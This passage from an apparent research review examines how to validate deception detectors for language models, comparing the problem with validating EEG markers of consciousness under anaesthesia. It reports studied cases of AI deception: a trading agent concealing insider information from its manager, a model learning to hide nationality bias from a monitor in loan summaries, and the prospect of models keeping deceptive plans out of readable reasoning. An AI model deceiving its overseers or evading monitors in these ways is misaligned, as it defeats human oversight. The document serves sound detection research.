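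| Sevoflurane and carbachol | 0.38 (rats woke) | 1.0 (rats woke) | 0.32 (did not wake) | 0.97 (did not wake) |
| Awake, after the gas | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 1.0 |

Both measures look like good markers in the first two rows, but the third row shows that coherence depended on the gas, since it stayed low even in rats that were trying to get to their feet. Complexity depended on carbachol, since it returned to roughly its waking level whether or not the rats woke.

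The evidence against coherence is stronger than the evidence against complexity. Pal and colleagues judged wakefulness from spontaneous movement, because the sealed chamber prevented them from testing whether a still rat would respond. The parietal group could have been conscious but motionless, in which case complexity correctly indicated their state. If they were unconscious, a drug that acts on the acetylcholine system might raise complexity without restoring consciousness. This possibility is relevant to PCI's success with ketamine, which raises acetylcholine in the cortex, although Pal and colleagues measured complexity in ordinary EEG and not in the response to a pulse, as PCI does.

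Drugs can also have unexpected effects in injured brains. Maschke, Duclos and Blain-Moraes (2022), in *Paradoxical markers of conscious levels*, gave propofol to three patients in a vegetative state. Propofol should reduce complexity or, if a patient is already unconscious, perhaps leave it unchanged. Complexity fell in two patients but rose in the third, who regained consciousness within three months. A second proposed marker, how strongly activity at the front of the brain leads activity further back, normally weakens under propofol but strengthened in at least one hemisphere of all three patients. Maschke and colleagues chose these cases because they were paradoxical, so the cases do not indicate how common such reversals are, but they do show that a marker may behave differently in the patients who need it than in healthy volunteers.

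A marker built using one intervention may be detecting effects specific to that intervention, much as a deception probe may be detecting the instruction to lie. Collecting more data with the same intervention will not reveal the mistake, so researchers need to test the marker on interventions that were not used to build it. *Dissociations between neural activity and conscious state* (Frohlich, Crone and colleagues, 2023) recommends looking for people whose brain activity is abnormal but whose behaviour shows that they are conscious, such as children with certain rare genetic disorders. EEG complexity tracked consciousness in those children but failed in paralysed volunteers, so a marker that works in one new setting may still fail in another.

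## The case that interventions can validate a detector

Situations that expose a faulty marker of consciousness, such as being awake but paralysed, are rare in people. Researchers can create comparable situations in a neural network almost at will, which is the main reason to think that interventions could validate a deception detector.

### Measurement as a causal claim

A barometer's reading correlates with storms because both depend on air pressure. Turning the needle by hand does not cause a storm, but lowering the pressure around the barometer moves the needle. The barometer therefore measures pressure, although it also helps predict storms.

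On the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, X causes Y if some intervention that changes X also changes Y. By the same reasoning, a detector measures a state if its score changes when we change only that state.

The "nothing else" condition is hard to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a drug that has no effect on an illness. Patients who take it recover more often, but only because receiving treatment has a placebo effect. The article lists four conditions that rule out such cases. The table applies them to a test in which researchers instruct a model to deceive and check whether a detector's score rises.

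| Condition | How a detector test could violate it |
|---|---|
| The intervention alone determines the state | The model sometimes ignores the instruction, so its intent still depends on its training |
| The intervention does not affect the score by a route that bypasses the state | The detector responds to the word "lie" in the instruction |
| Nothing that causes the intervention affects the score by another route | Researchers give the instruction mostly with hard questions, and difficulty raises the score |
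| The intervention leaves other causes of the score unchanged | The instruction also makes answers longer, and length raises the score |

Assigning the instruction at random satisfies the third condition. The second is harder to meet, and at least one of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested probably violated it.

Researchers can test a detector this way without assuming that it works. They need evidence that the instruction changed the model's intent and did not affect the score by another route. Because they have no trusted detector of intent, that evidence has to come from elsewhere, as the waking reports did for PCI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses similar reasoning to answer a charge of circularity against Woodward. Recognising an intervention on X requires some causal knowledge, but not prior knowledge of whether X causes Y.

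### When activations represent a state

A stricter test is whether the activations that produce a detector's score represent the internal state. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets out three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding wrote about properties of language such as parts of speech, but the criteria could also apply to deception.

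A probe that performs well on new examples satisfies the information criterion, but testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention. Suppose that after "the man with the children," a model assigns 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are." If the model relies on information that the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two probabilities closer to 50%. A switch from "is" to "was" would also change the output, but it would not support the claim that the model relies on this information.

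Harding defines removal in terms of how certain probes are. An intervention that turns activations h into a(h) removes information about a property Z if

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

where g(h) is the set of probabilities that a probe assigns to the possible values of Z, and H is their entropy, −Σ p log₂(p). Probabilities of 99% and 1% have an entropy of 0.08 bits, while 50% and 50% have an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two options allow. Nobody knows exactly how the model's later layers extract the information, so the inequality should hold for every accurate probe that might plausibly resemble them. Probes for other properties should meanwhile give almost the same probabilities as before, which shows that the intervention removed little else. Researchers cannot train a probe for every other property, but they can compare the side effects with those of random interventions of the same size.

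Researchers can test for misrepresentation by correcting the representation and checking whether the model's output changes. Suppose a model wrongly calls "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Editing the activations until the probes identify "waltzes" as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. A similar test might separate honest mistakes from lies. If a model gives a false answer because it misrepresents a fact, correcting the representation should correct the answer. If the model is lying, the representation is already correct, so the edit should make little difference.

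Philosophers disagree about whether the third criterion is needed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out and objects to Harding's definition of representation as relative to a particular task. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the criterion as redundant for its own purposes. Harding does not present the three criteria as strictly necessary and sufficient.

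The use criterion matters most for a deception detector. A signal that is only a by-product of deception may disappear in a new setting while the deception continues. This is less likely if the model uses the signal, perhaps to keep a false story consistent, because losing it would make the model worse at deceiving unless it had another way to do the same job.

### What networks allow and brains do not

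Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine neuroscientists who can record any activity in a brain and alter it with unlimited precision. Researchers already have this kind of access to artificial networks, limited mainly by computing power. Neuroscientists have far less access to even simple animals such as the worm *C. elegans* (Lindsay, 2022, *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*).

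This access removes several difficulties that anaesthesia researchers faced. A researcher can save a conversation with a model and continue it in two copies that differ by one sentence or one steering vector, whereas an experimenter cannot observe the same volunteer at the same moment with and without a drug. Researchers can also record a model's activations directly, instead of measuring through the skull and averaging the responses to 200 magnetic pulses to get a clear signal. They can repeat a test on a network thousands of times, whereas Bajwa and colleagues had only five dreamless awakenings to compare with their volunteers' dreams.

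Interventions on a network are also easier to reverse. Midazolam still affected brain activity after mice had woken, but steering ends as soon as the researcher stops adding the vector. It also leaves the weights unchanged. Text the model wrote under steering stays in the conversation and can influence later answers, but researchers can avoid this by going back to a copy they saved before the intervention.

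Complete access to a network also makes failures more informative. Lindsay notes that when an analysis of brain data fails, neuroscientists can blame an unrecorded region or an uncontrolled change in the animal. With a network, they have to consider that the method may be at fault.

However, researchers can control activations precisely without having precise control over intent. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that determines whether two pairs of objects either both match or both differ. Researchers suspected that it first compared the objects within each pair and then compared the two results. They could not find those intermediate results in any group of individual units. They found them only after rotating the coordinates of a layer, because each result was spread across many units. Intent in a language model, if it exists, is probably at least as spread out. Until researchers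 locate it, they can only change it indirectly and check whether they succeeded, as anaesthesia researchers do with consciousness.

One tool for validating a detector is the interchange intervention, which replaces some of a model's activations with those it produced for a different input. Because the inserted values come from the model itself, the edit is less artificial than adding a vector of arbitrary length, although the combination of old and new activations may still be unusual.

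### The anaesthesia method applied to deception

Each step of the anaesthesia method has a counterpart for deception detectors.

1. Induce deception in several independent ways. Researchers could tell a model to deceive, put it in a situation where honesty would cost it its goal, or train a model organism. Two differently worded instructions to lie are like two drugs that act on the same molecule, so the second adds little.

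2. Check separately that the model's intent changed. As with the dog and its sceptical owner, researchers could see whether the model changes its approach when the reader already knows the truth, or when the reader's belief no longer affects the model's goal.

3. Find cases in which the model's words and its intent come apart.

4. Let the model return to honesty. When researchers remove the instruction or the steering, the score should fall, provided that they restart from a copy without the earlier deception in it.

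5. Set the threshold on cases with known labels, before looking at the results that matter.

6. Apply the detector unchanged to unclear cases, starting with those for which there is some other evidence, such as agents whose logs contradict their reports.

The third step needs two kinds of case. The counterpart of paralysis is changing the model's words without changing its intent. A model might recite a false line from a script, or make an honest mistake because its source is wrong. The detector's score should stay low even though the words are false.

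The counterpart of ketamine anaesthesia is intent to deceive without the usual outward sign, as when a model misleads someone using only true statements. The detector's score should be high in such cases.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers questions for a used-car dealer, and a buyer asks about a car's gearbox, which is failing. The table shows four possible answers with invented scores from two detectors. Each detector raises an alarm when its score is above 4.

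| What happens | Intent to deceive | False words | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model says that the gearbox is failing | No | No | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| The dealer's file wrongly lists the gearbox as sound, and the model repeats this | No | Yes | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| The model knows about the fault but mentions only that the car passed an inspection, which did not cover the gearbox | Yes | No | 6.2 | 1.5 |
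| The model knows about the fault and says that the gearbox is sound | Yes | Yes | 7.0 | 6.9 |

An ordinary test compares honest true answers (first row) with deliberate false ones (last row). A's score rises by 6.0 and B's by 5.7, so both detectors look good. The middle rows show that they measure different things, because B flags the honest mistake and misses the misleading true statement.

With the full table, researchers can separate the effect of intent from the effect of false words. Intent raises A's score by 5.2 when the words are true and by 5.6 when they are false, an average of 5.4. False words raise A's score by only 0.4 without intent and 0.8 with intent, an average of 0.6. For B, the averages are 0.6 for intent and 5.1 for false words. A's scores are what one would expect from a deception detector, while B detects falsehoods.

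A lie detector would produce a third pattern, with low scores on both middle rows, because the model in the second row believes what it says and the model in the third says nothing false. But if the model knowingly recited a false line from a script, a lie detector should score high and a deception detector should not. Testing both recitals and honest mistakes is therefore useful.

Even with these scores, A might be responding to the instruction that created the intent rather than to the intent itself. If researchers had told the model to sell the car at any cost, that instruction would be present in both rows with intent and absent from the others. They could check by keeping the instruction but giving the model a car with no faults. The model would then have no reason to deceive the buyer about the gearbox, so A's score should fall if A detects intent.

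### Precedents in neural networks

Researchers have used interventions to test probes for simpler states, with the clearest success in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the game. It learnt to continue games with legal moves without being given the rules or shown a board. A nonlinear probe classified each square as empty, black or white from the model's activations, with an error rate as low as 1.7%.

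Li and colleagues then edited the activations until the probe's output was a board that differed in one square. If the model used this information, its predicted moves should be legal on the edited board. They counted each missed legal move and each predicted illegal move as an error. In 1,000 positions that could occur in a real game, the model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. In another 1,000 positions that legal play could never produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

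The Othello result is strong evidence because the model's moves can be checked without the probe. Editing activations until a probe gives the desired answer proves nothing by itself, but the rules of Othello determine exactly which moves are legal on the board the edit is meant to represent. A deception detector can't be checked this way because no rules determine what a deceptive model will write next.

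Li and colleagues had found that linear probes were poor at classifying discs as black or white. In a follow-up paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each disc as the current player's or the opponent's. A linear probe then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black and white. Adding the probe's direction to the activations changed the model's moves as predicted, with an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. The model had a simple representation of a slightly different concept from the one researchers first looked for, and a search for deception could miss its target in the same way.

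*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to everyday concepts such as honesty, using a method modelled on neuroimaging. To find the related activity, the researchers compared a prompt that required the function with a reference prompt that did not. They proposed four kinds of test for the result. Correlation tests check whether the activity predicts the concept. Manipulation tests check whether increasing or suppressing the activity changes behaviour. Termination tests remove the activity and check whether performance falls, and recovery tests then restore the activity to see whether performance returns.

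In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a representation of whether a statement is true. They asked LLaMA-2-13B about the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and replaced the model's activations, one token and layer at a time, with those for the same statement about Toronto. Some replacements that shifted the answer towards "true" were at the end of the statement, where the model could have combined the city and the country into a judgement. In later experiments, interventions made models treat false statements as true and vice versa.

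A truth probe might instead detect whether text is probable, since true statements are often more predictable. Marks and Tegmark therefore included negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", a larger LLaMA model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the statement false. Truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63 across their negated statements about cities, so a probe for probable text would tend to give the wrong answer. Negation served the same purpose here as paralysis did in the EEG studies.

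The closest recent example to a deception detector is *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026), which tests whether a model's numerical rating of its own emotional state, such as how happy it is, matches a probe for that state. Martorell and Bianchi first had to validate the probes, which covered wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models. In one test, they steered each model in opposite directions along a probe and asked another model which of the two responses better expressed, for example, happiness. This judge chose correctly between 63% and 97% of the time, with a median of 82%, where guessing would give 50%.

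In the other test, they told the models to respond "in the happiest way possible", or in the opposite way, and deleted the instruction before measuring the probe's score on the response. The happier response, or its equivalent for the other states, scored higher in all 32 combinations of model and state, and significantly higher in 31. Deleting the instruction kept the probe from responding to its wording, but the responses themselves still differed. Both tests changed the model's words along with any internal state, so a probe for happy-sounding text would pass them. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that their probes may measure expressed emotion. Ruling that out would require cases from the middle rows of the two-by-two table, such as a cheerful line from a script.

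In Martorell and Bianchi's main experiment, asking a model to rate its state moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of its last response moved it just as far. A follow-up question used as a manipulation check can therefore disturb the state it is supposed to check. Martorell and Bianchi could avoid this by putting each question to a separate branch of the conversation, leaving the original undisturbed.

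### Tests of necessity and sufficiency

Zou and colleagues' termination and recovery tests suggest a more systematic audit, in which researchers test whether a probe's direction is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. To test necessity, they ablate the direction and see whether the behaviour weakens. To test sufficiency, they steer along the direction and see whether the behaviour becomes more common, then steer the opposite way and see whether it becomes rarer. The effect should grow with steering strength.

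Both tests need a comparison with random directions, like the one in Elazar and colleagues' ablation experiment. Martorell and Bianchi found that steering along a probe changed the model's rating of its own state in the expected direction in 25 of 32 cases. In two models they also steered along 20 random directions of the same length. Only four of the eight probe directions in those models had a larger effect than every random one.

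Negative results can also mislead. Steering may change nothing because it was too weak, and ablation may change nothing because the model has another way to produce the same behaviour. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, Othello-GPT often computed the legal moves before it had computed the whole board, so it probably had more than one way to find them. Even a clear result in either test is only indirect evidence about a detector, because a direction that steers a behaviour well may detect it badly, and vice versa.

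An audit should also look for simple cues in the text. Suppose a probe appears to detect whether a model believes it is being monitored, and every monitored conversation contains a particular tag. Researchers could delete the tag and, as a control, delete a random passage of the same length from other copies. If the probe stops firing only when the tag is missing, it may be detecting the tag itself. It may also be detecting the belief, if the tag was the model's only evidence of monitoring and deleting it removed the belief too. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell the model about the monitoring in different words, or keep the tag and explain that it no longer means anything.

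## The case that the comparison with anaesthesia fails

Sceptics argue that researchers have no equivalent of a patient's report on waking for a language model, so a detector's score could track an intervention perfectly without anyone learning whether the model had been deceptive. Much of this argument comes from Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who examined the examples others had used to test deception detectors and concluded that researchers lacked cases they could confidently label as strategic deception.

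### Reflex and strategy

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect's body misleads predators, and the insect cannot prevent this. An opossum plays dead by instinct, but only when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will believe, and would play differently against someone who seemed to know the cards. Smith and colleagues want researchers to test detectors on cases like the bluff, because reflexive and strategic deception may have little in common inside a model. A detector that caught every strategic lie might miss reflexive deception, and would then look poor on a test that mixed the two.

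The same behaviour can come from a plan to deceive or from a habit. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learnt to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which the monitor did not catch. The model might have planned to conceal its reasons, or it might have picked up a habit of writing critically about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but they think further investigation would be needed to find out.

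They also grant that researchers can change what the model has reason to believe about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a review of deception in language models, recommends varying incentives and oversight. If researchers stated in the prompt that nobody would check the loan summaries, a model that was hiding its reasons might stop hiding them, while a habit would probably persist.

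This is a good answer to the worry about reflexes, but it assumes that the model takes the new prompt at face value. A model might instead treat a sentence about its audience as part of a story, or as a hint about what to write.

### Roleplay and deceit

Language models have usually been reluctant to deceive when acting as ordinary assistants, so researchers often give them a character to play. MASK, a benchmark that compares what models state under pressure with what they believe, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. Only the agent knows about a recent incident, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the facility was "100% secure", but surrounded the line with descriptions of the agent's rigid posture and adrenaline.

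MASK would count this reply as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues suspect the model was writing fiction. An actor who speaks the same line on stage knows it is false but deceives nobody, because the audience knows too.

To test this, they showed several Google models the MASK prompts, and prompts from real applications for comparison, and asked whether each was a system prompt the model would be likely to encounter in deployment. Every model except Gemma 3 27B, one of the smaller ones, rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than the real ones. Because a yes-or-no question about realism might itself arouse suspicion, they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person most likely to have written each prompt. It very often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine learning engineer for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the real ones.

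Both tests show what a model concludes when someone draws its attention to the prompt. It may not have reached that conclusion while answering the president. The stage directions are better evidence on this point, because Gemini wrote them before anyone asked about realism.

A model may also write something false because it is trying to follow instructions. In an early version of another dataset, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, explains that the correct answer will help build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, then added that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's goal. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to disclose this. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was probably refusing in the only format the user allowed, although it might have been trying to deceive and failed to suppress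 its usual disclaimer.

A LessWrong commenter replying to Smith and colleagues doubts that the distinction between roleplay and real deceit applies to language models. A human actor has a real personality and will drop the role if the theatre catches fire. Training gives a model the character of a helpful assistant, but this may be only the character it plays most often. On this view, the important question is whether the model would abandon a deceptive role once the stakes were real.

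This is a reason to worry about in-character deception, since a model could do real harm without leaving the role. It does not help validate a detector, because it doesn't settle how to label the secret agent's answer. Watching whether the model drops the role in an emergency would be informative, but as the same commenter points out, researchers can't easily stage a convincing emergency without creating a real one.

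### Prompts that change what a model believes

To identify a lie, researchers often ask a model a question in a neutral setting, ask it again under pressure, and label the second answer a lie if it contradicts the first. This assumes that the model's belief stays the same when the prompt changes.

Smith and colleagues tested the assumption by telling Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. If Gemini then introduced itself as Qwen, the usual method would count this as a lie. They followed up with "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" After a MASK prompt, this question almost always made the model identify itself as Gemini again. After the simple system prompt, Gemini generally kept saying it was Qwen. It gave up the claim only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or in response to contrived prompts that resembled attempts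 to break its safety training.

They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, which would make the answer honest. They rejected the alternative, that Gemini was merely obeying its system prompt, because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same lasting effect. That argument is not decisive, because an obedient model might also treat the two prompts differently. A request to stop roleplaying clearly cancels an instruction to pretend, but it does not clearly cancel a statement of fact. It is therefore uncertain whether the answer should be labelled a lie. If Gemini did believe the prompt, a good lie detector would give its answer a low score, and researchers would count this as a miss.

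Another reply to Smith and colleagues on LessWrong is more hopeful. Its author argues that, for many factual statements, researchers can measure whether a model believes them, so they should study statements that a model believes to be false and leave deceptive intent aside. The reply cites *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which trained new facts into models and measured how deeply the models believed them. One of its criteria is whether a model uses the new fact in related tasks, such as a rough estimate that depends on the fact only through several steps of reasoning.

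Smith and colleagues agree that falsehoods are easier to elicit than strategic deception, but expect the same three problems to return. A model can produce a known falsehood by reflex, a line of fiction may not count as false, and beliefs can still shift with the prompt. Direct questions are also least reliable when a model is keeping up a lie, which is when researchers most need them, because all its answers may fit the lie. Indirect tests like those of Slocum and colleagues are more promising, since a model can hide a belief's consequences only if it anticipates them.

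These doubts apply to large datasets as well as odd cases. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples by putting models in 12 settings designed to produce lies. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidate lies with full information about each case, and about 25% of the labels changed. This figure measures only how often two labelling methods disagree, since GPT-5 is not an independent source of truth about another model's beliefs.

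Hopkins and colleagues then trained models to answer whether they had lied. The resulting detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the kinds of lie in their training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Drawing on Smith and colleagues' argument, Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a company's press officer may hold different beliefs while in character. Some labels would then be wrong, and the detector would learn to recognise a change of context. They also suggest that a model may have no access to the causes of its own answers and so cannot learn to report them. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

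### Written reasoning and trained models

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes contains a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept that such a plan usually makes the label clear. But if every positive example contains explicit words about deception, a detector that responds to those words will pass the test, and any deception the model did not write down will be labelled "honest". Testing a detector this way would be like testing a marker of consciousness only on people who are talking. Deleting the written plan before applying the detector would remove the words, but might also remove the intent.

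The remedy may also stop working as models improve. More capable models can do more reasoning without writing it down. They might also learn to write it in code, or might reason entirely in their activations. A model that knew people were reading its reasoning would have reason to keep a deceptive plan out of it.

Another proposal is to train deception into a model, so that researchers know what they put there. Smith and colleagues were initially optimistic about this approach, but their main objection is that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of desired outputs) shapes what a model does and only indirectly what it believes. Like the model trained to claim that the sky is green, a model trained to give false answers may not be lying.

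Researchers can target belief more directly by training a model on invented documents that treat a false claim as established. Slocum and colleagues found that this sometimes fails to implant the belief, especially if the claim is implausible. Researchers therefore still have to check what the model believes, using the same imperfect methods they would use on any other model. Training the model to hide its belief makes this check harder, because it removes the behaviour that would have confirmed the belief. Cooney and colleagues have since built models whose hidden beliefs they verified, which answers part of this objection.

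Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, provide some evidence that training on falsehoods doesn't necessarily make a model deceptive. They asked Qwen 2.5 32B to infer the gender of bloggers from 400 posts, and it committed to the wrong answer 29% of the time. They trained one version of the model on transcripts with correct answers and another on transcripts with wrong ones. Then they asked both versions about unrelated subjects that the Chinese government censors. Training changed the answers, but the two versions adopted the government's framing and deflected questions to the same extent.

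The model might not have known that its wrong answers were wrong. Africa and Pfau therefore also trained it on 34 persuasive wrong answers to posts for which a probe could recover the true gender 74% of the time. Dishonesty on other tasks increased only weakly and not on every test. The training set was small and the probe was far from perfect, so stronger training might have had more effect. Other researchers have found that some narrow training does lead to broadly bad behaviour. Still, a developer who trains a model on false statements cannot assume that the model will become deceptive.

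Smith and colleagues are more optimistic about studying agents at work, because an agent's actions can contradict its words, but realistic tasks offer many innocent explanations for a misleading report. Researchers could also hope that a detector trained on simple cases will work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues object that nobody could confirm this without the missing strategic examples, though they do not predict that the detector will fail. They add that a company would need such confirmation before it took a costly step, such as withdrawing a model, because of a detector's score.

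### What a deceptive output leaves open

A program that tosses two coins can produce a statement that looks deceptive. One coin decides whether the program writes that it will trade on insider information, and the other decides whether it writes that it will admit this to the user. In a quarter of runs, the result is a plan to trade without telling the user, although nothing in the program aims to mislead anyone. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses this example to introduce four mistaken inferences about deception, and tests them on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

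| Name | Mistaken inference |
|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | The model reports an earlier choice, so it had already made that choice |
| Selection misattribution | The model gave a false answer, so it preferred that answer |
| Utility misattribution | The model prefers a false answer, so the benefit of misleading someone must be part of the reason |
| Emergence misattribution | The model behaves deceptively in a new situation, so the goal or strategy must have originated in the model |

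Deferred commitment is most relevant to the comparison with anaesthesia because it concerns reports about the past. In a guessing game, Shkolnikov gave a model ten numbered options, told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", and later asked which one it had chosen. A language model's state depends only on the text so far, and the text up to that question was the same in every game, so the model was in the same state each time. Its answers nevertheless ranged over all ten options, so they cannot all be reports of a choice it had made when it wrote "DONE".

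When the prompt stated which option was the secret choice, the models retained that information. They later gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, and in a separate test they recovered its value in all 160 cases.

A model's confession may have the same weakness as the answers in the guessing game. A model that says it was lying three turns ago may be inferring a plausible explanation from the transcript. People can also invent memories, but a volunteer who wakes from ketamine has at least had the chance to form a real one. Researchers can instead return to a saved copy of the model and measure its activations without questioning it.

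Selection misattribution arises because models usually choose each token partly at random. Shkolnikov showed models an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions with clear answers, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. The procedure for choosing tokens usually ruled out the false answer. Where it did not, about one sampled answer in five was false, and some of these came from models that had given the true answer a higher probability. With an open model, researchers can avoid the mistake by reading the probabilities before the model selects a token. Shkolnikov measures a preference for concealment as

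q = P(D) / (P(D) + P(T))

where P(D) is the probability of the deceptive answer and P(T) the probability of the truthful one. If a model gives the deceptive answer 30% and the truthful answer 60%, q is one-third, so the model favours the truth even if it happens to produce the lie.

The remaining experiments reconstruct a well-known test that Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues published in 2023. The model plays Alpha, a trading system that has bought shares after a colleague passed on a secret tip about a merger. Alpha's manager, Amy, then asks whether it had inside information. Smith and colleagues criticise this test too, because the model may see itself as playing a character rather than deceiving anyone.

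Shkolnikov varied what Amy knew to test whether the models were responding to the chance of misleading her. In one version she had only Alpha's report, and in the other she had already seen the tip. Nothing Alpha reported would affect the shares. When Amy had not seen the tip, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. This resembles testing whether a dog keeps whining in front of a sceptical owner, and the models' behaviour did depend on what the listener knew.

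The result is less solid than those averages suggest. The differences were 59 and 25 points when "yes" was the honest answer, but only 8 and 1 when the question was reversed so that "no" was the honest answer. A settled strategy for misleading Amy should not depend so heavily on how she phrases the question. The sentence telling the model that Amy knows also repeats the fact she asks about, which might lead the model to admit it without reasoning about her beliefs. In a follow-up with new wording, some manipulation checks failed, and Shkolnikov could not establish that Amy's beliefs explained the effect.

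Shkolnikov also varied whether concealment would protect Alpha's gains or forfeit them. The comprehension checks for these rules failed, so Shkolnikov does not treat the results as evidence about payoffs. Without the checks, a reader might have concluded that the money did not affect the models' behaviour.

The final experiment examined where the deception came from. One prompt told Alpha to protect its gains and explained that naming a secret source would forfeit them. Another added the tactic of attributing the trade to public analysis and leaving out the source. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, so supplying a goal and a motive was far from equivalent to supplying an explicit plan. Shkolnikov did not preregister this experiment, and it does not show that models cannot devise such a plan themselves. A model given no tactic in the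 prompt may still have learnt one from its training data.

Emergence misattribution is a serious problem for claims that models have deceptive goals of their own, but it matters less for a detector. An employee who misleads a customer on the manager's orders is still deceiving the customer, and Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside the system.

### Misleading with true statements

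*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) uses the example of a court case in which an examiner asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered that his company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had one himself. The used-car dealer's remark about the inspection is also true but misleading.

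Berger tested whether language models can deceive without lying. The test used 97 factual questions, each with an honest answer, a lie, and an answer that was misleading but not false. For the question of what hippos eat, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Berger told three small models to deceive without lying and showed them two worked examples. Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama 3.1 8B chose it 67 times, compared with about 32 expected by chance. Mistral 7B chose it only 22 times.

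Berger then trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, using statements alone for some probes and statements that followed a question in a short dialogue for others. Berger applied the probes to all three kinds of answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that each probe flagged.

| Model | Probe trained and tested on | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
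| Llama 3.1 8B | Statements alone | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Statements alone | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | Statements alone | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | Dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |

The probes trained on isolated statements detected lies far better than they detected misleading answers. Probes trained on dialogues detected more of the misleading answers in every model, and Berger suggests that they may have picked up something about deceptiveness as well as truth.

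The dialogue probe may simply be responding to answers that do not fit the question, such as a remark about African predators in reply to a question about hippos. When the statements were shown without the question, the probes still flagged the misleading ones roughly twice as often as the honest ones, or more. Without the question there is nothing to be misled about, so the two kinds of statement must have differed in some other way. Finally, Berger supplied the answers that the probes scored, so the models were processing misleading text and had not necessarily chosen to mislead anyone.

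The conceptual point still holds, and this kind of deception may be common. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that language models playing the social deduction game Among Us deceived mostly through vague or evasive statements. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, written after a lie-detection competition, warns that agents on long tasks may deceive through omissions and distorted reports that contain no clearly false claim.

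Smith and colleagues suggest follow-up questions as a partial remedy, but these work only if someone already suspects what is missing. Berger recommends a more direct solution, which is to look for a model's representation of what its listener believes. None of this counts against testing detectors with interventions, since a good test would include statements that are true but misleading.

### How the two targets differ

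Anaesthesia research treats consciousness as a condition of the whole person. Researchers begin with awake, talking volunteers as their positive cases, because nobody doubts that they are conscious. The volunteers also have no motive to mislead the researchers afterwards.

Strategic deception combines a belief, a goal and a view of what the listener will think, and an intervention may change one of these without the others. Telling Gemini that it is Qwen may change its belief. A profit target changes Alpha's goal, and a sentence about what Amy knows changes Alpha's view of the listener. A manipulation check for deception has to cover all three. Researchers also have no language model that everyone accepts as a positive case. A written plan to deceive comes closest, but the plan may belong to a character the model is playing. A model that is deceiving people also has a reason to deny it, which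 makes its own report less reliable.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that anaesthesia researchers had no direct measure of experience either, and made progress by combining waking reports with other imperfect evidence. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands a direct measurement of deception, but it does not give deception researchers an agreed starting point, and they may be uncertain about every positive example they have.

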